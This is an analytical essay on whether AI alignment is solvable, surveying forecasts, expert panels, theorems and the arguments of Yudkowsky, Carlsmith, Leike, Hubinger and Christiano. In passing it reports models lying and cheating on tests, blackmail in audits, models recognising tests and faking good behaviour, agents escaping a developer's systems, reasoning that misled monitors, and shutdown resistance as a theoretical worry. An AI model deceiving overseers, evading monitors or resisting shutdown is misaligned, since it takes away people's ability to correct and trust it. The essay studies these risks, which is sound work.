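|---|---|---|
| AI will far surpass people and could then kill everyone | Empirical | Progress stalls near human level, or very capable systems still depend on human help |
| Careful developers cannot hold back for long, because others catch up | Empirical, largely political | A worldwide halt that governments can verify |
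| Weak, safe systems cannot protect the world from dangerous ones | Empirical | A safe system that makes dangerous ones much harder to build or use |
| Methods that work on weaker systems will fail on dangerous ones | Empirical | Methods that keep working, without repair, through large jumps in ability |
| Training does not reliably instil the intended goals, and capable systems resist correction | Partly theoretical | Researchers correctly predict which goals a training method will produce |
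| People cannot tell a system's aims from its outputs or its internals | Empirical | Tools that find deliberately hidden aims in blind trials |

The theoretical part concerns shutdown. A machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Yudkowsky and his colleagues looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it. They didn't find one, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

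By definition, nobody can repeat a failed critical try. But it is an empirical question whether such a try lies ahead, and how much people can learn beforehand from systems too weak to kill anyone.

### What MIRI says now

*The Problem* (2024) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human ability, citing AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human. It thinks superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethal. But it says governments can still prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive policy.

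MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated this condition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the wording "anything remotely like current techniques" (as quoted in Lawfare). Aligning a superintelligence by today's methods would therefore refute the forecast, but aligning one by a quite different method would not.

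Later statements have been no more hopeful. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left above 50%. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year since the book in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* and describe how AI agents got out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies. Such incidents support the premise that training does not reliably instil the intended goals. They also show that developers were still getting chances to fail and learn from it, which Yudkowsky expects to run out.

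Critics have concentrated on how suddenly that will happen. One reader of *The Problem* argued on the forum LessWrong that a takeover looks about three times less likely if people have three years to work with nearly human-level AI before superintelligence arrives. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which revisits the 2022 list, argues that developers' methods only have to carry over from one model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, rather than all the way from GPT-3. A commenter replied that small steps don't help if a model at some point realises that it could get away with acting on different values.

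### Carlsmith on motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger seriously and has sketched how people might avoid it. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes the claim that superintelligent AI agents might become able to disempower humanity permanently from the claim that they might be motivated to do so, and urges listeners to judge the two separately. People who find the first far-fetched can still ask how hard it would be to build an AI that could disempower humanity but wouldn't.

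The central difficulty is that nobody can safely test this directly. Developers can watch an AI only in situations where it has no real chance of taking over, and they need it to behave well in the first situation where it has one. In the August 2025 essay on which he based the talk, Carlsmith proposes four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, and check accurately that it does.
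2. Make sure that it isn't faking, which would mean behaving well in order to mislead the people who are checking.
3. Study how good behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another, until researchers can predict that it will carry over to the dangerous ones.
4. Give the AI instructions that rule out taking over.

On this view, the dangerous case does have to go right the first time, as Yudkowsky argues, but earlier experience will be more useful than he expects. If the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, predicting its behaviour in a new situation is an ordinary scientific problem, and researchers can run as many safe experiments on it as they like. The AI also needs only a reliable disposition to follow instructions, not perfect values.

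The second step is probably the weakest, because a model that recognises tests can pass them whatever its aims. The first step also gets harder once models do work that people can't evaluate.

### The same results, read differently

Researchers at AI companies have published both hopeful and worried assessments, sometimes from the same company. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been so optimistic. A year earlier, he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests.

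Leike relies mainly on automated audits, in which one model tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Anthropic's models did much better in November 2025 than in May, and OpenAI's and Google's also improved. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice it was being tested, and the model then behaved better. That counts against the idea that it had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. But Leike wrote before the incidents of summer 2026, which Anthropic's audits had failed to predict.

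Leike's plan is to build a trustworthy model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and let it work out how to align superintelligence. He doesn't claim that anyone already knows how. Another hopeful essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, imagines 10,000 such researchers working at ten times human speed, which would do 25,000 years of work in three months. A reader of Leike's essay objected that the amount of work may not be what matters, because human science corrects itself when different groups make different mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to make the same ones.

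Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, gave a worried assessment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late 2025. He agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but thinks developers have met only the easy version of the problem, in which models write down their bad reasoning and people can read it. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which alignment might be as hard as inventing the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, or settling whether P = NP. Hubinger thinks it is still quite possible that alignment is as hard as Apollo.

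He also gave probabilities, dating from early 2024, that each of three causes of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

| Cause | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, at sufficient scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | no new figure |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | no new figure, still his main concern |

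He lowered the first estimate because models trained only to predict text had remained predictors even as they grew much larger. The long tasks worry him most because a model learning to run a business, for instance, earns more reward if it gathers money and influence. Developers had done little training of that kind when he wrote, so the good results until then were little evidence about its effects. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

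Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, falls between the two. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. He thinks the best news is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use one model to monitor another. If that changed, researchers would struggle even to measure alignment.

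Outside the companies, opinions have moved in both directions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that new models are too expensive and improve too gradually for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage, so people can fail many times and recover. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

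Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). That alone doesn't make failure likely. If three approaches each had a 40 per cent chance of working and failed independently, at least one would work 78 per cent of the time. But if a common weakness made all three fail together, the chance would stay at 40 per cent. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10 per cent in the next year (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026) and near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

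Hardly any of these people think that alignment is impossible in principle, and most agree that current models are not the real problem. They disagree about whether methods that work on systems people can check will still work on systems they can't. According to Reed's summary in notes to a podcast interview, Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, said in June 2026 that the companies' plans might work but that there is no compelling evidence that the methods will carry over.

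An invented example shows how much a forecast depends on whether alignment methods keep working and whether developers notice when they fail. Suppose that the methods have to survive ten upgrades of a model, with a 95 per cent chance of working at each. They survive all ten about 60 per cent of the time. If developers also notice and repair nine failures in ten before serious harm, the figure rises to 95 per cent. Now suppose that the models in the last three upgrades are beyond human understanding, so nobody notices failures, and the methods have a 50 per cent chance of working each time. The figure falls to 12 per cent. Optimists and pessimists could agree about the first seven upgrades, so seeing those go well would do little to settle their disagreement about the last three.

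### What panels of experts expect

Individual researchers' estimates range so widely that a survey might seem a better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe directly, meaning that more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios:

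| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary does not give the spread of these answers or the response rate. A median of 10 per cent could mean that nearly everyone said about 10, or that half the panel said 1 and the rest said 10 or more.

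The question isn't quite about alignment either, since it would count a plague that terrorists made with the help of a perfectly obedient AI. It would also exclude a violent takeover that disempowered everyone but killed fewer than 10 per cent of people, although Carlsmith's concern includes such a takeover.

Estimates varied widely in a smaller survey, taken in February 2026 at a meeting of leaders in the field of existential risk. Fifty-nine attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent, the middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. The sample includes only attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, and people rarely attend such a meeting unless they already think the risk is serious. Some respondents put extinction below 10 per cent but thought disempowerment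 much more likely, a large difference that the combined figures do not show.

In an older survey with a broader sample, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey dates from October 2023, before most of the evidence in this debate existed.

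AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. If 45 per cent of respondents held some view, the share among everyone contacted could in theory be anywhere from 7 to 92 per cent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The true figure is probably much closer to 45, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organisers worked hard to reduce non-response bias. It also mentions a larger survey of AI researchers with a response rate of only 4 per cent.

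The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than who replies. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5 per cent. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People whose answers depend this much on the format can hardly have had a definite probability in mind. Experts may be more consistent, but a survey that uses only one format can't show whether they are.

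### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Weather forecasters make thousands of predictions, so we can check how well calibrated they are. Nobody can build such a record for human extinction. No one would be left to check the forecast if extinction happened, and we learn little about the forecaster's calibration if it doesn't.

An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent. Suppose we trust both groups equally now and humanity reaches 2100 without such a catastrophe. The sceptics had given that outcome a probability of 99.88 per cent and the concerned group 80 per cent, so the odds would shift in the sceptics' favour by a factor of only 1.25. We would still give the concerned group a 44 per cent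 chance of having made the better forecast.

Bolder forecasts for shorter periods are easier to test. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers not to worry about extinction within five years, though he thinks AI carries many real risks. If humanity is still here in 2036, anyone who had ruled out extinction by then will have given survival at least twice the probability that Soares did.

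Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano's 50 per cent as the chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can. If the companies slow down and no takeover follows, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition will not have been met. Christiano would presumably welcome that outcome, since he made the forecast partly to persuade them to slow down.

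One remedy is to ask about earlier events that both sides can observe. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two AI forecasters, disagree about whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20. If it happens, the odds that Kokotajlo's view is right rather than Erdil's rise by a factor of at least 2.5. If it doesn't, those odds fall by a factor of at least 1.6. Either result would give us more evidence in about two years than we could get from the question about 2100 in seventy.

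The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that it will happen by 2035. Experts also gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because the models had already been released.

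Forecasters who are right about the near future may still be wrong about the distant future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of forecasters, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad. Their median predictions for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. That is a reason to listen to them about the speed of progress, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right about the danger.

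Questions about alignment itself would be more useful. For example, before a new model is trained, both sides could predict whether last year's methods will work on it without changes, whether auditors will find aims another team has hidden in it, and whether it will behave the same way with real customers as it does in audits. These questions resolve within months and directly concern the premise on which the two sides disagree.

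Mechanize, an AI start-up, has complained that the case for doom is unfalsifiable. A reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, points out that an AI may not try to escape unless it believes it could succeed, so good behaviour in weak models proves little. This is a fair point about one kind of evidence, but people who predict doom still need to name some result that would lower their estimate of its probability. The premises in Yudkowsky's argument suggest several.

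### Aeroplanes, atoms and perpetual motion

People often turn to history when direct evidence is scarce. The review in Lawfare notes that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also "used to seem unattainable" to support the claim that superintelligence is possible. The same examples could equally support hope that it can be aligned.

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in the early 1900s that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practical flying machine. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within weeks, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

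Other declarations have proved correct. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, or proposals for trisecting the angle or squaring the circle. It was right about all three, though it relied on a long run of failed attempts. No one had yet formulated the law of conservation of energy or proved either geometrical construction impossible.

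These claims rest on different grounds. Newcomb and Rutherford reasoned from the methods they knew, although birds fly and radioactive atoms release energy, which hinted that more was possible. The law against perpetual motion applies to every method. No comparable law forbids aligned AI, so Newcomb's and Rutherford's errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who calls it impossible merely because known methods fail.

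Mistaken claims that something was impossible are a much weaker reason to distrust Yudkowsky than to distrust someone who says AI safety is impossible, because he predicts only that people will not achieve it in time. His forecast should be compared with projects that had a deadline. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release controlled fusion energy within two decades. Physics did not rule this out, but in 1975 nobody had a working fusion power station.

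First attempts at dangerous projects have a mixed record. Apollo 11 landed safely on the Moon in 1969 on the first try, though after many rehearsals. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected yield because its designers had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. They survived and corrected their calculations, but Yudkowsky worries about mistakes that would kill everyone.

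Counting such cases does not show how likely a declaration of impossibility is to be wrong, because they are not a random sample. Suppose that experts have declared 1,000 things impossible and were right about 900 of them. Writers retell the mistakes more often, so 50 of the 100 wrong declarations become famous, but only 18 of the 900 right ones do. A reader who knows only the famous declarations would conclude that experts are wrong 74 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

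The record also leaves out the worst cases, because if some technology had killed everyone, no one would be here to list it. The fact that humanity has survived every invention so far is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Updating a forecast

People with different initial estimates can still agree on how a test result should change those estimates. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance that present methods will fail to align superintelligence, and researchers are about to test a new model for a certain kind of deception. The test has a 60 per cent chance of finding this deception if present methods will fail and a 20 per cent chance if they will succeed, since even a model whose deception can be cured may show some at first.

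The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 80 per cent that the methods will fail means odds of 4 to 1. If the test finds deception, the odds triple to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent, because that result is three times as likely if the methods will fail as if they will succeed. Suppose that a second, independent test of the same kind then finds nothing. That result has a chance of 40 per cent if the methods will fail and 80 per cent if they will succeed, so the odds halve to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent.

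| Starting estimate | After the first test finds deception | After the second finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 10% | 25% | 14% |

Finding deception was more informative than the good result that followed, so the two together multiply the odds by 1.5. All three people end up more worried than they began, and they still disagree widely.

The same arithmetic partly supports the complaint that predictions of doom are unfalsifiable. Anyone who becomes more worried when a test finds deception has to become less worried when it finds none, although the two changes needn't be equally large. People can consistently ignore a clean result only if they think a dangerous model is as likely to pass as a safe one, and in that case they shouldn't be alarmed when a model fails either.

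The second test is weaker evidence if the developers have trained the model to pass it since the first test. A clean result is then about equally likely either way, so the estimate should stay near 92 per cent.

The size of a change in someone's estimate also implies how strong the evidence behind it must be. If we take the middle of each range, Hubinger's estimate of the risk from models that only predict text fell from 7.5 to 3 per cent, which implies evidence about two and a half times more likely if those models are safe than if they are not. Dalrymple's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 45 to 6.5 per cent, which implies evidence about twelve times more likely if AI will not cause extinction than if it will. Good behaviour by current models could be that strong only for someone who thinks they would probably have behaved much worse if later models were going to be lethal.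 Hubinger and Yudkowsky both deny this.

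## What goes wrong when the two claims are confused

People who confuse theorems about AI safety with forecasts make four common mistakes. Each starts from a claim that may well be true but skips a premise that needs its own evidence.

### From "no guarantee is possible" to "it will fail"

In early October 2026 a Ukrainian news site ran a Russian-language article, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). It attributes the finding to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* but gives no author or title. The article contains no new mathematics. One of the two obstacles it describes is Rice's theorem, which Rice published in the same journal in 1953. Most likely, somebody mistook a reference to his paper for a new study.

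The article also misstates Rice's theorem, concluding that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely. The theorem rules out a single program that settles such questions for every AI, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one.

The other obstacle is computing time. The article uses the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It correctly calculates that trying every route, at a billion routes a second, would take 77 years for 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30. But a method from 1962, which builds long routes out of the best short ones, needs only about 400 million steps for 20 cities, or less than a second at the same speed. In 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. The worst cases may still be intractable, but the article's figures don't show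 that. Its example of a safety check has six settings with ten possible values each. The same computer could try all million combinations in a thousandth of a second.

The article itself is more careful than its headline. It describes delivery companies that find nearly perfect routes in seconds and AI developers who build effective systems without absolute guarantees.

*The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from Rice's theorem and similar results that limits on guarantees undermine the promise that, with enough ingenuity, AI will remain safe and controllable. The argument lacks a premise about how often systems without a guarantee fail. No airline can guarantee that a flight will arrive, yet only about one flight in several million ends in a fatal accident. The post also argues that an effective safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees, but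 some checks are much simpler than that. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof about a far larger program.

Yampolskiy adds the premise that partial safety is worthless when extinction is possible. With that premise, the argument is valid, but it concludes only that advanced AI will always carry an unacceptable risk, not that the risk is high.

Headlines about hallucination similarly dropped the conditions of a theorem. Another example is InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) ("The limit of superintelligence"), which claims that Turing's halting theorem refutes the "technological singularity" because no machine could solve every problem. But people can't solve every problem either, and a machine could surpass us at everything we do while still being unable to tell whether some programs stop.

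### From "the proof fails" to "it will succeed"

Few people make this inference openly, but a company could plausibly rely on it. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, an essay posted on LessWrong, proposes a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. One reader imagined a senator citing such a proof and a chief executive replying that it is irrelevant to the company because one of its assumptions doesn't hold for the company's systems and another is science fiction.

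The executive may be right about the proof, but the company still needs evidence that its own system is safe.

The history of neural networks shows how long the gap between escaping a proof and succeeding can last. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The best-known limit concerns a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose that the inputs have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and that the unit switches on when the total weight of the active inputs exceeds a threshold *t*. It then has to meet four conditions:

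- *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*, so that either input alone switches it on;
- 0 ≤ *t*, so that it stays off when both inputs are off;
- *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*, so that it stays off when both are on.

The first line gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, which contradicts the last condition.

A network with one more layer can do the task easily, and researchers knew this at the time, but most of them had no practical way to train such networks until the mid-1980s. An enthusiast who replied in 1969 that the proof did not cover deeper networks would have been right, but would still have waited about fifteen years for one that learned well.

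### From "possible in principle" to "we will manage it"

Homi Bhabha's failed 1955 forecast about fusion is a clear case of this confusion. He pointed out that hydrogen bombs already released fusion energy, that nothing known to science ruled out controlling its release, and that less than fifteen years had passed since the first fission reactor. The first two points are good reasons to think controlled fusion is possible. Only the third concerns timing, and it is weak evidence because the speed of one project says little about the speed of another.

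In debates about AI, the usual evidence that alignment is possible is that some people are both intelligent and good. A reader of the essay about the atmosphere suggested that we could create an aligned superintelligence by simulating the wisest and most moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. This reasonably answers the claim that no aligned superintelligence can exist. However, nobody knows how to simulate a human brain, and the essay's author replied that so much power might expose even a moral person to new temptations.

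Even a proof that the right system exists may not help anyone find it. In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, a mathematician at Cambridge, and two colleagues proved that for some problems there are accurate and stable neural networks that no training algorithm can reliably produce to the required accuracy. The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* reports that they next want to work out which networks algorithms can compute and which of those people can make trustworthy. Similarly, anyone who forecasts success in alignment has to show that people will have a method for finding a safe system, enough time to use it, and some way to recognise the system.

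### From "not achieved so far" to "impossible"

The Information ran its headline saying that alignment "might be impossible" a week after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. A reader could easily think that this failure had made Stuart Russell doubt that anyone could align AI.

Russell made a narrower claim, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible"). He said people think the only solution is to build machines that are perfectly aligned with us, know exactly what we want and help us get it, and he called that goal unattainable. He regretted introducing the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014, and thought it wrong to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

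His reason was that our goals are hard to state in advance. In the myth, King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. In a laboratory, people can foresee most of what a robot might do when told to go to the lift. They can't foresee what a powerful system might do in the wider world, so Russell thinks the standard approach of giving a machine a fixed objective will eventually break down.

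This is an informal argument against one way of making AI safe, not a theorem, and it doesn't rest on the failure of one model. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a different way, which Russell has long proposed. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here, so Russell's machine would need further assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences. But his proposal makes sense only if a machine can be safe without knowing exactly what we want.

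Remmelt Ellen comes closer to inferring impossibility from failure. Ellen points to two decades of unsuccessful work on controlling AI and compares it to the search for perpetual motion. Ellen also has a theory of self-maintaining machinery that predicts control will fail, but grants that the problem could turn out to be solvable but very hard. In mathematics, long periods of failure have ended in both solutions and proofs of impossibility. People tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded, and tried to square the circle for over two thousand years before Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible.

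The long failure to solve alignment is evidence that it is unsolvable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely we would have been to solve it by now if it were solvable. Suppose we start with even odds that alignment is solvable. If a solvable problem would have had a 30 per cent chance of being solved by now, failure lowers the probability that alignment is solvable from 50 to 41 per cent. If the chance was only 5 per cent, the probability falls to 49 per cent. Very few people worked on alignment for most of those two decades, so the 5 per cent figure is probably closer to the truth.

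### Who has to prove what

Ellen's main complaint is about the burden of proof. Ellen argues that nobody should assume a solution exists without showing that it does. Researchers should define "control", "general AI" and "safe" precisely, then work out whether the three contradict one another. Ellen also argues that a funder that has bet tens of millions of dollars on a solution existing should spend at least a few million finding out whether a solution is impossible.

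Others reply that without a proof either way, solvability is a matter of probability. A reader of the atmosphere essay doubted that proving mathematical certainty impossible would stop anyone who could still claim to be 99.9 per cent sure.

Ellen's demand for proof is too strong as a rule about what to believe, because engineers have rarely proved beforehand that their projects could work. Even a proof that some safe design exists would be little evidence that a company's next model is safe.

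The demand is much stronger as a rule about what to do. Someone who wants to expose everyone to a risk owes them evidence that the risk is acceptable, and "nobody has proved it impossible" is not such evidence. Those who appeal to probability have to say what the probability is and where it comes from. A company that was 90 per cent sure its superintelligence was safe would accept their point completely, but the remaining 10 per cent would still be a compelling reason not to switch it on.

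Another reader of the same essay thought that an impossibility proof would change little, because we shouldn't start something we can't control while alignment is unsolved. That seems right about launching a system today. But whether alignment is unsolved or unsolvable matters when people decide what to do next, so Ellen's suggestion about funding still holds even if the rest of the argument fails. The money should reward an answer in either direction, though. A different reader made this point about the prize, and the essay's author accepted it.

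### What each claim would justify

If a theorem is valid and its application premise holds, people should give up the goal or change it. More time and money will not help, and a pause until the evidence improves would never end. One reader of the atmosphere essay remarked that if the outcomes we want are contradictory, we have "a reason to pick a different goal". Colbrook says in the University of Cambridge article that the mathematicians who discovered paradoxes in the twentieth century kept doing mathematics but "had to find new paths". Similarly, engineers who accept that no program can check every system can still build systems that are easy to check.

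A pessimistic forecast instead supports more time, more research, or a halt until the evidence improves. MIRI forecasts a catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and argues that governments should therefore respond rapidly. Their response could prevent the catastrophe without proving the forecast wrong, because the forecast only covers what happens if such AI is developed.

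Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also disagree about how to act on a forecast. Amodei proposed that companies "pace the frontier", and compared this to the safety car that slows a Formula 1 race without stopping it. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) ("Don't slow down, certify") reports Russell's objection that safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. A new airliner enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He suggested that under Amodei's plan, developers would resemble a Boeing that launched a new aircraft every year and hoped to finish the tests in time. Russell's demand is stricter, but it also rests on the assumption that some AI systems could eventually pass, since otherwise requiring certification would amount to a permanent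 ban.

Confusing the two claims leads to bad policy. People who treat a forecast that safety is unachievable in practice as a proof that it is impossible may cut the research that could have proved the forecast wrong. Others may spend decades waiting for a breakthrough that cannot come, because they mistook a proof of impossibility for a forecast. When we don't know which situation we are in, halting the most dangerous systems while researching both kinds of claim is reasonable in either case.

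### How much evidence is "adequate"

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

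The proposal follows earlier statements by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his position is that OpenAI will withhold further scaling by itself if it has to, but needs international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety bars. Pachocki also suggested defining the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A measure like this could show that a model has reached a limit, but not whether the safeguards are good enough to go past it, so most of the proposal depends on what counts as "adequate".

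If "adequate" meant a guarantee, the first limit would be a ban for as long as nobody can verify large models. The limit would be far too weak if "adequate" meant only that tests had found nothing seriously wrong, since a model might recognise the tests. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that a conclusion can be probably right even when the evidence for it is inadequate.

Aviation uses a standard between these extremes. Certification rules require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Flying a prototype for that long would take about 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

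The calculation requires parts that people understand and failures that are independent. AI developers can rarely show that they have either. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the model's misleading reasoning also misled the monitors that read it. Russell's comparison with aircraft sets a sensible aim, but AI developers can't yet produce the kind of evidence that makes aircraft certification work.

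The total risk also depends on the number of limits. If each decision to pass a limit carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, ten decisions carry a total chance of nearly 10 per cent. Keeping the total to 1 per cent would require a chance of about 0.1 per cent per decision. Evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe would also be useful only at the early limits.

An agreement that used the word "adequate" would therefore need to state the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, who checks the estimate, and which results would stop a model. OpenAI sometimes stops models without such a published rule. It scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and, as Jackson notes, had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns. But these decisions don't tell outsiders what standard the next model must meet. To help test a proposed standard, one team could secretly train a model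 to misbehave and see whether the checkers would approve it. If they would, the same evidence cannot be adequate for a model that people understand less well.

### Two templates

Much of this confusion would be harder to fall into if claims came in a fixed form. A claim based on a theorem could read:

> No system in [class] can achieve [goal] if [assumptions]. This applies to [real system] because [application premise].

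A forecast could read:

> Using [methods], [actors] will fail to reach [success threshold] by [deadline], with probability [number]. The probability would fall if [evidence].

Two recent theorems fit the first template well. One is the result about public advice by Conitzer and colleagues. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) presents the other, which extends the limits on verification to computers with finite memory. It uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether some finite structure makes it true. A program can in theory check any one finite computer state by state, but no program can answer every question about finite computers of all sizes.

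| Part of the claim | Conitzer and colleagues | Gumbau Mezquita |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Advice that helps a defender without helping an attacker | Certifying safe behaviour without error, in every case and in a feasible time |
| Systems | An AI advising players who have less computing power or information | All highly expressive general AI systems |
| Main assumption | The advice is public | Inputs are unlimited, or the hardware may be of any finite size |
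| Application premise | The company cannot tell defenders from attackers | People need one certifier for the whole class, not a proof about one system |

The application premises are my own reading of what a company would have to establish, and both are open to challenge.

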